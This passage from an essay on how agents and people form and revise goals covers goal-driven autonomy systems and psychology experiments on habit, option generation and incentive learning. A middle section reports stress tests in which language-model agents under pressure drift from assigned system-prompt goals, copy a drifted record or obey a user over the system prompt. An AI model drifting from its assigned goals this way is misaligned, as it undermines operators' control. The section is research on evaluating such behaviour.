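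Tileworld is much less informative about where goals come from. In the standard version, the agent knows where every hole is and how many points each is worth. It adopts a goal by choosing from a complete list, so the simulation can't show how an agent with an open-ended range of options would come to think of any of them. The agent drops a goal when the hole has gone or a better one has appeared. Unlike Pollock's unhappy traveller, it never fills a hole and then wishes it hadn't, and it never drops a goal because it was wrong about what the goal was worth.

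An experimenter could give the holes misleading labels. Suppose blue holes are labeled as worth 10 points but take 5 away from the agent's score. An agent with Pollock's ability to learn the value of features would fill a few, notice the effect on its score, and lose its desire to fill blue holes. Cariani suggests a step in this direction, which is to let the agent see what a hole is worth only when it is close by. Experiments like these could measure how quickly an agent should give up on a kind of goal that keeps turning out worse than expected, especially if the labels were sometimes right. The designer would still decide what earns points, just as Pollock's agent doesn't choose what makes it like its situation.

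## Artificial agents that set or change goals while running

A Tileworld agent picks its next hole from a complete list, but no designer can list every situation a ship might meet at sea. From about 2010, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and their colleagues built agents that could add new goals when something unexpected happened, an approach they called goal-driven autonomy. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the approach with ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program that controlled a ship in a simulator for training naval officers.

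### How a surprise becomes a goal

When ARTUE makes a plan, it also predicts what the world should look like after each action. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes the four steps that follow: the agent detects a mismatch between what it predicted and what it observes, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now.

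*Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes a scenario in which ARTUE's ship has the goal of carrying cargo between two points. Then lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins. ARTUE compares its predictions with its observations and finds unpredicted signs of a storm. It looks for assumptions that would explain them, such as that a storm is approaching.

Next, ARTUE consults rules that experts wrote. One rule might specify that the ship should be in shelter if there are signs of a storm. Each rule also gives its goal a fixed level of importance. Shelter ranks above the delivery, so ARTUE plans a route to shelter and leaves the delivery pending. When another ship starts to sink, ARTUE adds the goal of rescuing the people on board.

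The rules resemble Pollock's optative dispositions, since ARTUE adopts the goal of shelter without evaluating whether shelter is worth having. But hunger can give Joan a goal even if she expected to be hungry, whereas ARTUE forms a new goal only after a prediction fails. If it had predicted the storm, it would not have formed the goal of shelter this way.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes a later system based on ARTUE, in which an underwater vehicle's explanation of what it hears determines whether it changes its goal. The vehicle starts with the goal of surveying an area. If it hears an unexpected engine, it concludes that another vessel is nearby and carries on. If it also hears sonar pings, it concludes that the vessel is hostile and forms the goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stop, it concludes that the hostile vessel has gone and resumes the survey.

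The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, where the other vessel was still simulated. These trials show that the four steps can run on a small computer at sea. Because the researchers had decided in advance that the vehicle should retreat from pings, the trials don't show whether it chooses its goals well.

### Whether the extra steps help

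Molineaux, Klenk and Aha compared ARTUE with versions that lacked some of its parts and concluded that every part was necessary. In 2013 they tested an agent that could change its goals against one that planned only once and one that replanned but kept its original goal. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) reports that the agent that could change its goals did better than both.

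This is not very surprising, because an agent that only replanned in the storm might find a safer route for its cargo but would have no reason to rescue anyone. The comparison mainly shows that a fixed goal works badly when success depends on things the goal leaves out.

Aha gives fuller figures for a later agent that controlled a team of four aircraft in simulated air combat. The researchers replaced its parts with simpler ones and had the versions fight each other. The full agent won 127 of 200 battles and lost 50 against a version with all of these parts simplified. It also beat each version with only one simplified part.

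The most informative comparison is with a version that had a simpler mismatch detector, which noticed only incoming missiles. The full agent also noticed such things as low fuel and better targets. It changed its goals about five times as often and won more battles. This is decent evidence that an agent benefits from noticing more reasons to change its goals, but some of the benefit may have come from better plans for the same goals, because a mismatch could also lead the agent to replan.

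McKenney and Ruml have a more basic objection to experiments that remove parts of an agent. Such experiments can show that a particular design needs a part, but not that all agents need it. An engine built around a carburettor won't run properly without it, for example, but some engines use fuel injection instead. McKenney and Ruml built an agent that has no list of goals and tries to keep the cost of what happens low. It considers several ways the world might be, plans for each as if it were certain, and makes the move with the lowest average cost.

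One agent is a ship that protects four cargo ships from hidden submarines on a 7-by-7 grid. The penalty is 1 for moving and 20 for a hit on a cargo ship. Suppose the agent simulates 30 possible worlds, and in six of them a submarine will hit a cargo ship unless the agent moves now. The average penalty for staying still is 6/30 × 20 = 4, which is more than the penalty for moving, so the agent moves.

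On 200 random grids, this agent did better than agents that patrolled a fixed route or went to help after an attack. It also started patrolling, although nobody had given it that goal. McKenney and Ruml liken the simpler agents to the ones that ARTUE's designers used for comparison, but they didn't test ARTUE.

Like AlphaZero, their agent shows that a program can act sensibly without explicit intermediate goals. But its environment didn't change while it was planning, and it looked only a few moves ahead. It had up to five options for each move, so looking five moves further ahead would multiply the number of sequences to search by up to 5⁵, or 3,125, unless it found shortcuts. As Pollock argued, goals are more useful to an agent that has no time for such a search.

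### Goals that nobody wrote down in advance

ARTUE can respond only to situations that its rules cover. Powell and colleagues therefore built T-ARTUE, a version that asks an expert which goal to adopt and generalises from the answers. In their tests, another program acted as the expert. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of the best performance after five practice runs in a submarine hunt and 15 in the iceberg scenario.

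T-ARTUE also needed the expert to criticise its choices after each run. Without any criticism it could fail catastrophically, because it had no other way to correct a wrong assumption made early on. It had no likes or dislikes to check its goals against, whereas Pollock's agent could in principle notice that it disliked the results of a goal.

A limited agent also can't form a goal in response to every surprise. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues point out that ARTUE has no formal basis for deciding which surprises are problems, so the experts who write its rules have to decide.

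In some recent work, agents check a user's task against standing directives, such as to keep out of a forbidden area. *R-HTN* (2026) distinguishes between noticing that the agent has entered the area, predicting that its plan will lead there, and changing the route to avoid the area while still completing the task. An agent that changes its route revises its plan but keeps the user's goal.

According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), AI systems still form goals in largely domain-specific ways, and long-term commitment to a goal remains difficult. Many current agents are language models (programs trained to produce text) connected to tools that let them act. They usually get their main goal from a written instruction, so experiments on them can reveal more about how agents keep goals than about how they form them.

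### Why an agent might stop pursuing its goal

Suppose an agent manages an investment fund with the instruction to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. After thirty quarters, it is buying shares in oil companies. It may have lost its goal without having a reason to change it, for example by copying what it did in earlier quarters. It may have revised the goal for a good reason, such as evidence that its purchases have no effect on emissions. Or it may be following a newer instruction from someone it believes is in charge.

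Losing the goal for no reason is a failure, revising it for a good reason is rational, and following a newer instruction is right or wrong depending on who gave it. The agent's purchases could be exactly the same in all three cases. Researchers often use "goal drift" for any departure from the original instruction, so a high drift score alone does not show that an agent is bad at managing its goals.

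### The stock-trading test

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage an imaginary firm's portfolio. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the text the model reads, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each quarter the agent received new information and bought or sold shares, but the shares that suited one goal did not suit the other.

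The experimenters then pressured the agent to depart from its goal. It received news of more successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and employees, and distracting technical questions. If it began to depart, it also received news articles praising the change. None of the messages directly told it to adopt a different goal.

The main drift score was the proportion of available money that an agent put into suitable shares without pressure, minus the proportion it put into them under pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. The highest possible score was 1.

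When the system prompt simply told the agent to maximise profits, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6 after 30 quarters. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9. When the goal was to minimise emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Nearly all the drift disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other consideration completely.

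The more capable models drifted most from the profit goal, and a few extra words in the prompt were enough to stop them, which doesn't look much like forgetting. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked better when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when they bluntly demanded a change. Perhaps the models took "maximise profits" to leave room for other concerns and treated the emails as reasons to change course, or perhaps they treated a stakeholder's complaint as an instruction. The test detects a change in behaviour, but it can't distinguish between these explanations and losing the goal.

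A second version of the test is better at detecting a lost goal. The system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions in the long run, but to pursue profit until it reached a target, such as a given fund size. The agent then had to return to reducing emissions and sell the polluting shares. In runs without pressure, an agent that kept pursuing profit after reaching the target had received no new reason or instruction to do so.

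Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs, including runs with pressure and runs in which it first pursued profit for 64 quarters, though in the hardest runs it kept slightly too many of its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old shares it left unsold.

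An agent could also fail this test because it didn't notice that it had reached the target. At the end of the runs with pressure, the experimenters therefore asked the agents what their goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. So GPT-4o mini probably failed at least partly because it had the wrong goal, though in these runs the messages may also have persuaded it.

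### Copying the past

Arike and colleagues also tested whether the length of the record caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking quarters with one long message that repeated a single fragment of text, and most drift scores were much lower. They then restored the original messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of random replies.

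The researchers concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of behaviour they find in their own record. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, this is a clear case of an agent losing a goal for no good reason, since random text is not evidence about what to invest in. But an agent that starts replying with random text has stopped pursuing any goal, rather than replacing one goal with another.

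In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. They told the agents to maximise profits and applied similar pressure for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

The experimenters then tried three other ways to make the newer models drift from their assigned goals. In a takeover test, each model continued for ten quarters from a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, while the pressure continued. In an edited-prompt test, the agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the experimenters changed the system prompt to give it the emissions goal. In a contradiction test without pressure, the system prompt was immediately followed by a user message telling the agent to minimise emissions instead. The "thinking" versions of models write out their reasoning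 before they act.

| Model | Takeover from GPT-4o mini | Edited system prompt | Contradicted by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered consistently | Switched goals | Kept the original goal in every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered consistently | Switched goals | Kept the original goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched goals | Mostly followed the user |
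| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued to drift | Switched goals | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Usually switched goals | Kept the original goal more often than the standard version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Usually drifted to some extent | Failed to switch | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Failed to switch | Third best at keeping the original goal |

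The takeover test can detect when a model loses its goal by copying a bad record, since the same models resisted the same kind of pressure when they had no such record to continue. But Menon and colleagues found that some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt specified that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. Without that sentence, an agent could reasonably think it only had to invest new money differently.

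The edited-prompt test detects whether an agent's past behaviour overrides its system prompt. The agent received no message about the edit. Its context contained an instruction to reduce emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which it had pursued profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, while most of the other models followed the instruction. The test can't show whether an agent would revise its goal for a good reason, because the agent received no new information about the goal's merits.

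The contradiction test isolates the tendency to follow a newer instruction. Menon and colleagues count doing so as a failure because the system prompt is supposed to take priority over a user's messages. The Gemini models resisted 30 quarters of emails and news but gave way to a direct request, so an agent's resistance to pressure is a poor predictor of whether it will obey a user. An agent that obeys the user has not necessarily lost its goal, just as an employee who follows her manager's later order has not forgotten the earlier one.

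### When keeping the goal looks worse

Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the administration sent messages urging it to put the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients whose order violated the original goal, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs could be in the wrong order. Moving one uninsured patient to the front would put two of those four pairs in the wrong order, for a score of 0.5.

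Most of the newer models kept to the original goal here too, except Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models also recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini than they did in the stock-trading test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio, and that the models' preferences between the competing values may also matter.

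The test counts it as drift when an agent lets a dying uninsured patient go first, though many people would think the agent had an excellent reason. It gives a perfect score to an agent that never changes the order, even as patients die. A high score could therefore mean that the agent lost its goal, revised it for a good reason, or obeyed the administration.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Even if newer models never drifted, the scores would still be hard to interpret, because an agent that can't revise a goal at all could also get a perfect score.

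A test of good revision would have to include cases in which the agent *should* change its goal. Such cases could be built on Cohen and Levesque's idea that an agent can hold a goal for a particular reason. The prompt could tell the agent to minimise emissions because the fund's only client requires it. In half the runs, the client would withdraw the requirement. In the other half, someone with no authority over the fund would send an equally insistent email in favour of profit. An agent that revised its goals well would reconsider its goal in the first half and keep pursuing it in the second. To check that the agent wasn't just obeying the client, the experimenters could add runs in which the client gives no new instruction but the agent learns that the client has closed its account.

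## Experiments on how goals and options come to mind

Most participants in psychology experiments get their goals from an instruction, as the stock-trading agents did. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, point out that experimenters usually train or instruct participants to pursue a set objective and ignore the goals they already had. Such experiments can show how people pursue a goal but not how they came to have it.

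Theories of learning have also tended to leave out goals. Reinforcement learning, a widely used mathematical theory of how agents learn from the rewards their actions bring, usually treats reward as a fact about the environment. But what counts as a reward depends on the agent's goal. Molinaro and Collins imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing. Reaching the friends is a reward for the first skier and a detour for the second, so nobody can predict what either will learn without knowing their goals.

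Molinaro and Collins suggest studying the choice of a goal like any other choice. People would learn how valuable various goals tend to be and choose between them partly by value. Molinaro and Collins admit that this is somewhat circular, since goals affect what people find rewarding, and rewards affect which goals they choose next. They think this feedback may really occur and could explain how people develop specific interests. For example, someone who sets out to identify one bird starts to notice others, enjoys identifying those too, and becomes a birdwatcher.

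### Choosing a goal by habit

Pollock thought that quick-and-inflexible modules propose many of an agent's goals. Habit is an obvious candidate for one. In this research, acting from habit means repeating what was rewarded before, without working out what it will lead to now. Planning means using knowledge of how the world works to predict the results of an action. It takes much more computation than habit, but it can adapt at once when circumstances change, while habit adapts slowly.

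In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people choose a goal by habit and then plan how to achieve it, whereas psychologists had mostly treated habit and planning as competing processes for controlling behaviour. A journalist, for example, may aim to get interviews every working day. That goal was worth pursuing yesterday and probably will be tomorrow, so she can adopt it without much thought. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident in hiding, so she has to plan each interview separately.

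To test this, Cushman and Morris needed a task in which habit and planning would lead to different choices. In one version, participants repeatedly chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two usually led to a red one. Every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose someone chooses action 1, presumably to get to blue, but lands in green and wins a reward there. A planner has no reason to change her next choice, because all four actions lead to green equally often. Someone with a habit of repeating rewarded actions will be more inclined to choose action 1 again. But if she habitually repeats rewarded *goals*, such as reaching blue, she will also be more inclined to choose action 3, even though she didn't just perform it.

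| How the person chooses | More likely to choose action 1 next? | More likely to choose action 3 next? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | No | No |
| Habit of repeating actions | Yes | No |
| Habit of choosing goals, then planning | Yes | Yes |

Across several experiments, participants became more likely to choose a different action with the same goal. This effect requires both habit and planning, because a habit alone would not connect action 3 with the reward, and someone who only planned would ignore the reward in green.

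Participants may have been reasoning from a false belief about the task rather than choosing a goal by habit. A participant who wrongly believed that aiming for blue made green more generous would also choose action 3, so the basic pattern of choices cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Morris (2022), in *Habits of thought*, reports further evidence that people keep setting goals that once brought rewards, even when they know those rewards are irrelevant to their current situation. But when participants had mentally grouped several button presses into a single sequence, they chose between sequences only by planning. So past reward doesn't seem to affect every kind of mental step in this way.

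### A rewarded goal that is easy to set aside

A goal chosen by habit would be a useful default if people could drop it when it no longer suited them. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding people for following a rule makes it harder for them to follow other rules (*Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*).

Eighty-six people looked at fields of moving, coloured shapes. On each trial, a symbol indicated whether they should judge the main colour, shape or direction of movement. Participants received a reward for 85 per cent of correct answers under one of these rules, chosen at random for each person, and for only 15 per cent under the other two. After six blocks of 96 trials and a short break, they did two more blocks, knowing there would be no more rewards.

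They were still slightly faster and slightly more accurate with the rule that had paid well. Someone who got 75 per cent right with the other rules would get about 77.5 per cent right with this one.

To measure flexibility, Ballard and colleagues arranged the trials so that only two of the three rules were in use at a time. They compared how well people followed a badly paid rule when it alternated with the well-paid one and when it alternated with the other badly paid one. If the well-paid rule had become hard to set aside, people should have done worse in the first case. Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign of this.

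Pollock would want a default goal to be this easy to adopt and drop. But the symbol told participants which rule to follow on every trial, so they never had to notice for themselves that a familiar goal had become the wrong one. That may be much harder than switching when told to.

### Dinner after dental surgery

People have to think of options before they can choose between them. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) proposed that people store a rough value for each option, based on how good it has been in the past. They suggested that options with high stored values come to mind, and people then work out how good each would be in the present case.

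In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they generally liked it, and again for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions. The researchers analysed the answers of 185 people.

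The restrictions were odd enough that the two ratings had almost nothing to do with each other (the correlation was 0.07). This made it possible to see which one mattered at each stage:

| Rating | Foods that came to mind | Foods people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Above the midpoint for general liking | 66% | About the same |
| Above the midpoint for suitability tonight | 49% | 85% |
| Below the midpoint for suitability tonight | 33% | 3% |

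General liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. When people chose from their lists, suitability mattered a great deal and general liking had no detectable effect.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. People may like most of the dishes they know how to cook, in which case even a random list would contain mostly liked foods. They may also forget what they considered. And someone might think of pasta simply because she eats it often. A further experiment tested this last possibility and found that how often people ate a food predicted whether it came to mind, but less strongly than how much they liked it did.

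### How a short list saves effort

Suppose that Joan knows sixty dishes and needs five seconds to work out how good each would be tonight. Considering them all would take five minutes. If she considers only the three she usually likes best, it takes 15 seconds. Here are the dishes that matter, with the others never worth more than these:

| Dish | Usual value | Value on an ordinary evening | Value after the dentist |
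|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Steak | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Pizza | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Omelette | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Mashed potato | 3 | 3 | 9 |

On both evenings she thinks of curry, steak and pizza. On an ordinary evening she chooses the steak, which is worth 9, and she wouldn't have found anything better with five minutes of thought. After the dentist, the best of the three is the curry, which is worth only 3. She doesn't think of the mashed potato because she doesn't usually like it much. She can't correct this mistake by comparing the three dishes more carefully, only by thinking of a fourth.

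Morris and colleagues used a simulation to find out how many options are worth considering. Their agents had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. It took 1 unit to work out how good an action would be in the present situation and 25 units to perform one. An agent that considered all 1,000 actions could find the best one but had time to perform it only once. An agent that relied entirely on stored values could act 41 times, but often chose badly. An agent that considered five options each time would have time for about 34 actions.

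The agents earned most by considering 2 to 12 options when stored values were a good but imperfect guide, or even a fairly poor one. They did much worse if they picked those options at random. Relying on stored values alone was best when they matched present values perfectly, or when they matched them fairly well and actions took little time to perform. When there were only 20 possible actions and each took a long time to perform, considering all of them was nearly as good as considering a short list.

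These simulated agents make similar choices repeatedly. Morris and colleagues did not intend the simulation to cover choices people make once in their lives, such as where to go to college. Nadia, the would-be barrister, faces such a choice in picking a career. She has no past careers to draw on, and a few more weeks of thought would be a small burden compared with decades in a job she hates. Considering only a few options works well for choosing dinner but could lead her to a poor choice of career.

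### Thinking of May

In the dinner experiment, nobody could know which foods a participant had failed to consider. Morris and colleagues therefore designed a task with twelve options, the months of the year. Participants first chose between pairs of months 132 times and learned how many points each month was worth, from 1 to 12. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose *third letter* comes late in the alphabet. (May is the best answer, followed by November.) The experimenters stressed that the points had nothing to do with this question.

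Even so, months that had been worth more points were more likely to come to mind. The effect was small but appeared in three experiments, with 1,023 people in the analysis. The trend implies that the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were roughly 25 to 40 per cent higher than those of thinking of a 1-point month. After a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

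The month experiment is better evidence than the dinner experiment because the researchers assigned the points at random, so a month's value was unrelated to how long participants had liked it or how often they had encountered it. It also suggests that past value matters most when people can't easily search their memories for what they currently need. People can search for soft foods fairly easily, which may be why suitability had some influence on the foods they listed. Searching for months by their third letter is much harder.

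The influence of past value also proved hard to reverse. In another experiment, some people named the dinner they would *most* want someone to cook for them, and others named the dinner they would *least* want. Those looking for a bad dinner were over six times more likely to think of a food they liked than those looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. If value were just another feature to search by, like a car's price, looking for bad options should be as easy as looking for good ones. The food result may partly have occurred because people know more good dinners than bad ones. A version with months avoided this problem and gave a similar result, but Morris and colleagues call it preliminary because it was statistically significant in only one of two rounds of data.

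In a larger version of the months task, half of the participants could only lose points, so the best month was the one that lost them the fewest. Unlike months with larger gains, months with smaller losses were not noticeably more likely to come to mind later. Morris and colleagues suggest that perhaps only gains affect which options people think of, or that very bad options are memorable enough to cancel out the advantage of the better ones. If only gains matter, this process would be of little help when every option is bad.

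### How far this matches Pollock's design

These experiments support Pollock's view that a fast process makes proposals and reasoning then accepts or rejects them. People in the dinner experiment thought of many unsuitable foods but rarely chose one. Reasoning seems good at rejecting a bad proposal, at least when someone has just stated why it is bad.

Pollock also wanted reasoning to add good goals that the fast process had missed, but the evidence for this is weaker. People thought of suitable foods somewhat more often than general liking alone would predict, so they could direct their search to some extent. But the researchers measured how good a dish was by asking the people who had thought of it, and someone who never thought of mashed potato could rate her curry highly without considering whether mashed potato would have been better.

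The stored values resemble Pollock's database, in which an agent records how much it has learned to expect from things like ice cream and sunshine. But Pollock's agent uses the database mainly to work out how good a plan would be. In these experiments, stored values influenced which options people considered but had little or no influence on how they chose between them. Even an agent that could work out the value of each plan from scratch might therefore need stored values to decide which plans to consider.

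The experiments provide less evidence about hunger, pain and the other dispositions that Pollock thought people are born with. Hunger can make Joan want to eat regardless of how good her recent meals were. Stored values may then make her think of curry. This would explain how she makes a goal she already has more specific, but not how she came to have it.

### Wanting something and expecting to get it

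Something can come to mind, and even seem attractive, without becoming a goal. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues have proposed that a goal forms when a person wants something and expects to be able to get it. On this account, Joan's wish to see the sea becomes a goal once she thinks she can get there.

This is more demanding than Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model, which requires only that the agent not believe the goal is impossible. Suppose Joan would love to sail but has never thought about whether she could learn. Under their model, she can adopt the goal and find out later. If she needs an expectation first, she may never look up the price of lessons. Pollock's hungry agent would have a similar problem, since it is supposed to adopt the goal of eating before considering where food might be.

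The accounts could agree if the expectation were allowed to be vague or automatic, as when a hungry person assumes there is food somewhere. The account would then be harder to test, because almost anyone with a goal could be said to have such an expectation. The dinner and months tasks can't settle the matter, since every participant knew she could name a food or a month.

### Goals that are worth practising

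People don't only go back to what has already paid off. If they did, nobody would give up an easy piano piece for a harder one. Molinaro and Collins describe evidence that people also choose goals by learning progress, which is how much their performance has changed recently. A simple way to measure it is

learning progress = success rate in recent attempts − success rate in earlier attempts.

Suppose Joan is learning three pieces on the piano and counts how often she gets through each without a mistake:

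| Piece | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Moderate | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Very hard | 5% | 5% | 0 |

She would practise the easy piece if she went by success alone, but the moderate one if she went by progress. After a month she may have mastered the moderate piece, so her progress on it will fall towards zero. By then she may be able to make progress on the very hard piece, which gives her a reason to switch. She can abandon a goal this way without deciding that it was a bad one. Pollock's unhappy traveller doesn't illustrate this kind of goal revision.

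In studies that Molinaro and Collins review, people choosing between learning tasks seemed to consider both how well they were doing and how fast they were improving. They tended to avoid the simplest tasks and the impossible ones, and moved on to harder goals as they got better at easier ones. But people also tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, as they would if they relied on stored values. Molinaro and Collins list how these influences combine as an open question.

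Pollock could fit these findings into his theory by saying that people like the feeling of getting better at something. Learning progress would then be one of many things that raise situation-liking. To distinguish this from a separate drive to learn, an experiment would need a task that people improve at quickly but don't enjoy. If they kept choosing it with nothing else to gain, progress would be influencing their goals independently of enjoyment.

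### Where a new aim could come from

These experiments are good ways to study how people select from options that are provided or already familiar. In a learning-progress experiment, participants choose between tasks that the experimenter has provided. The experimenters also supplied the blue and red states, and everyone in the months task already knew the months. Even in the dinner experiment, which had the most open-ended question, people were told to think of a dinner. None of these experiments shows how a person comes to adopt a goal they had never considered before, such as taking up sailing at fifty.

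People sometimes get new goals from each other. Molinaro and Collins describe "goal contagion", in which someone infers what another person is trying to do and adopts the same goal. This saves the effort of working out whether the goal is worthwhile, since somebody else has apparently decided that it is. Children sometimes adopt a group's goals even when they belong to the group only because they are wearing the same colour of T-shirt. People are more selective when they know more, and tend to copy those whose preferences resemble their own. This partly answers the question of whose suggestions Pollock's agent should accept. However, a copied goal is new only to the person who copies it.

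Children also make up goals when they play. In one set of experiments, children fetched objects efficiently when an adult asked for them, but added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when the task was a game. Nobody had rewarded them for following the pattern before, so stored value doesn't explain their choice well. Molinaro and Collins suggest that even pointless goals like this can be useful, because pursuing them lets children practise treating an ordinary state of the world as worth achieving.

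Molinaro and Collins think that mind-wandering and daydreaming may take the place of this kind of play in adults. Another recent argument is that mind-wandering helps planners find alternative goals. Bratman's planner saves effort by considering only options that fit what she already intends, and having a goal makes her notice things relevant to it. Both make her more efficient but less likely to come across a goal unrelated to her present one. If her thoughts drift from time to time, she may think of something she would never have reached by planning.

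The argument gives mind-wandering a sensible purpose but doesn't show that it serves that purpose well. Molinaro and Collins say researchers still know very little about how inventive goals help people acquire useful skills. A wandering mind may also return mostly to what has been rewarding before, just as people trying to think of a bad dinner mostly think of dinners they have enjoyed. To find out, researchers would have to record what people think about when their minds wander, then follow them long enough to see which thoughts become goals and whether people are glad they adopted them.

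## Experiments on whether desires follow what the agent knows

By Pollock's norm, someone who reaches a new goal and finds that she doesn't enjoy it should lose her desire for it, and someone who discovers that she enjoys something should come to desire it. To test whether agents follow this norm, experimenters have to control what an agent has learned about an outcome separately from how much the agent would enjoy it now. This is easier with rats than with people. A large meal makes food less valuable to a rat, and experimenters can control whether the rat has ever eaten a particular food on a full stomach.

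### Rats that had to eat to find out

The psychologist Bernard Balleine published the central experiment in 1992, and *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes its design. Half of the rats first ate some food pellets when they weren't hungry. All the rats then went without food for 22.5 hours a day and learned to press a lever for the same pellets. After the last training session, half of each group could eat as much ordinary food as they liked, while the others stayed hungry. Finally, Balleine gave them all the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything, so their pressing had to depend on what they already knew about the pellets.

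Sated rats pressed the lever as often as hungry rats unless they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach, in which case they pressed less. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use the term "incentive learning" for an animal's learning how good something is in a particular bodily state.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. Their rats worked for a flavoured drink, and the table gives the number of presses in the test as a percentage of the number in the last training session:

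| State when first tasting the drink | State during the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Rats that first tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty still worked for it when they were, so the early taste didn't simply put them off it. Once the lever produced the drink again, the rats that weren't thirsty worked less hard than the thirsty ones, which shows that the drink was worth less to them. Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages mean little. The odd-looking figure of 107 per cent was not reliably higher than those for the thirsty rats.

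In another experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for a different one. Each rat had tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. When tested without thirst, the rats worked less for the drink they had tasted when they weren't thirsty. Both drinks came in the same cage, so a general loss of interest in the cage can't explain this. The rats must have known which action produced which drink.

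Incentive learning can also make an animal want something more. *Animal emotion*, a review of theories of emotion in animals, describes rats that Balleine trained when they were well fed. Hunger made them press the lever more only if they had already eaten the food when hungry. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues report that rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot place kept avoiding it in a cold one until they had felt its warmth there.

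### What the rats didn't know

A sated rat that keeps pressing a lever for food pellets doesn't know that it won't enjoy them. It remembers them as very good because it has eaten them only when hungry. So although it looks like a person who wants what she knows she won't enjoy, its behaviour follows its evidence, and changes once it has tried the pellets while sated.

An exception supports this interpretation. Rats that have worked for a strong sugar solution when hungry don't work harder for it when thirsty, unless they have drunk it when thirsty before. With a weaker solution, they work harder as soon as they are thirsty, even without that experience. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, Dickinson and Balleine suggest that the weak solution tastes much like water, and the rats already know what water is like when they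 are thirsty.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes rat pups that did not look for food when deprived of it unless they had eaten in that state before. The same was true of water. Pollock treated the desire to relieve hunger as built in. The discomfort of hunger may be built in, but a rat has to learn that food relieves it.

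People can make the same mistake as the rats. Dickinson once ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He began to feel sick only when he got near the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The vomiting had given him an aversion to watermelon, but he didn't know this when he set out. This is only an anecdote, but it is hard to reconcile with Pollock's suggestion that people can always find out how they feel about something by imagining it.

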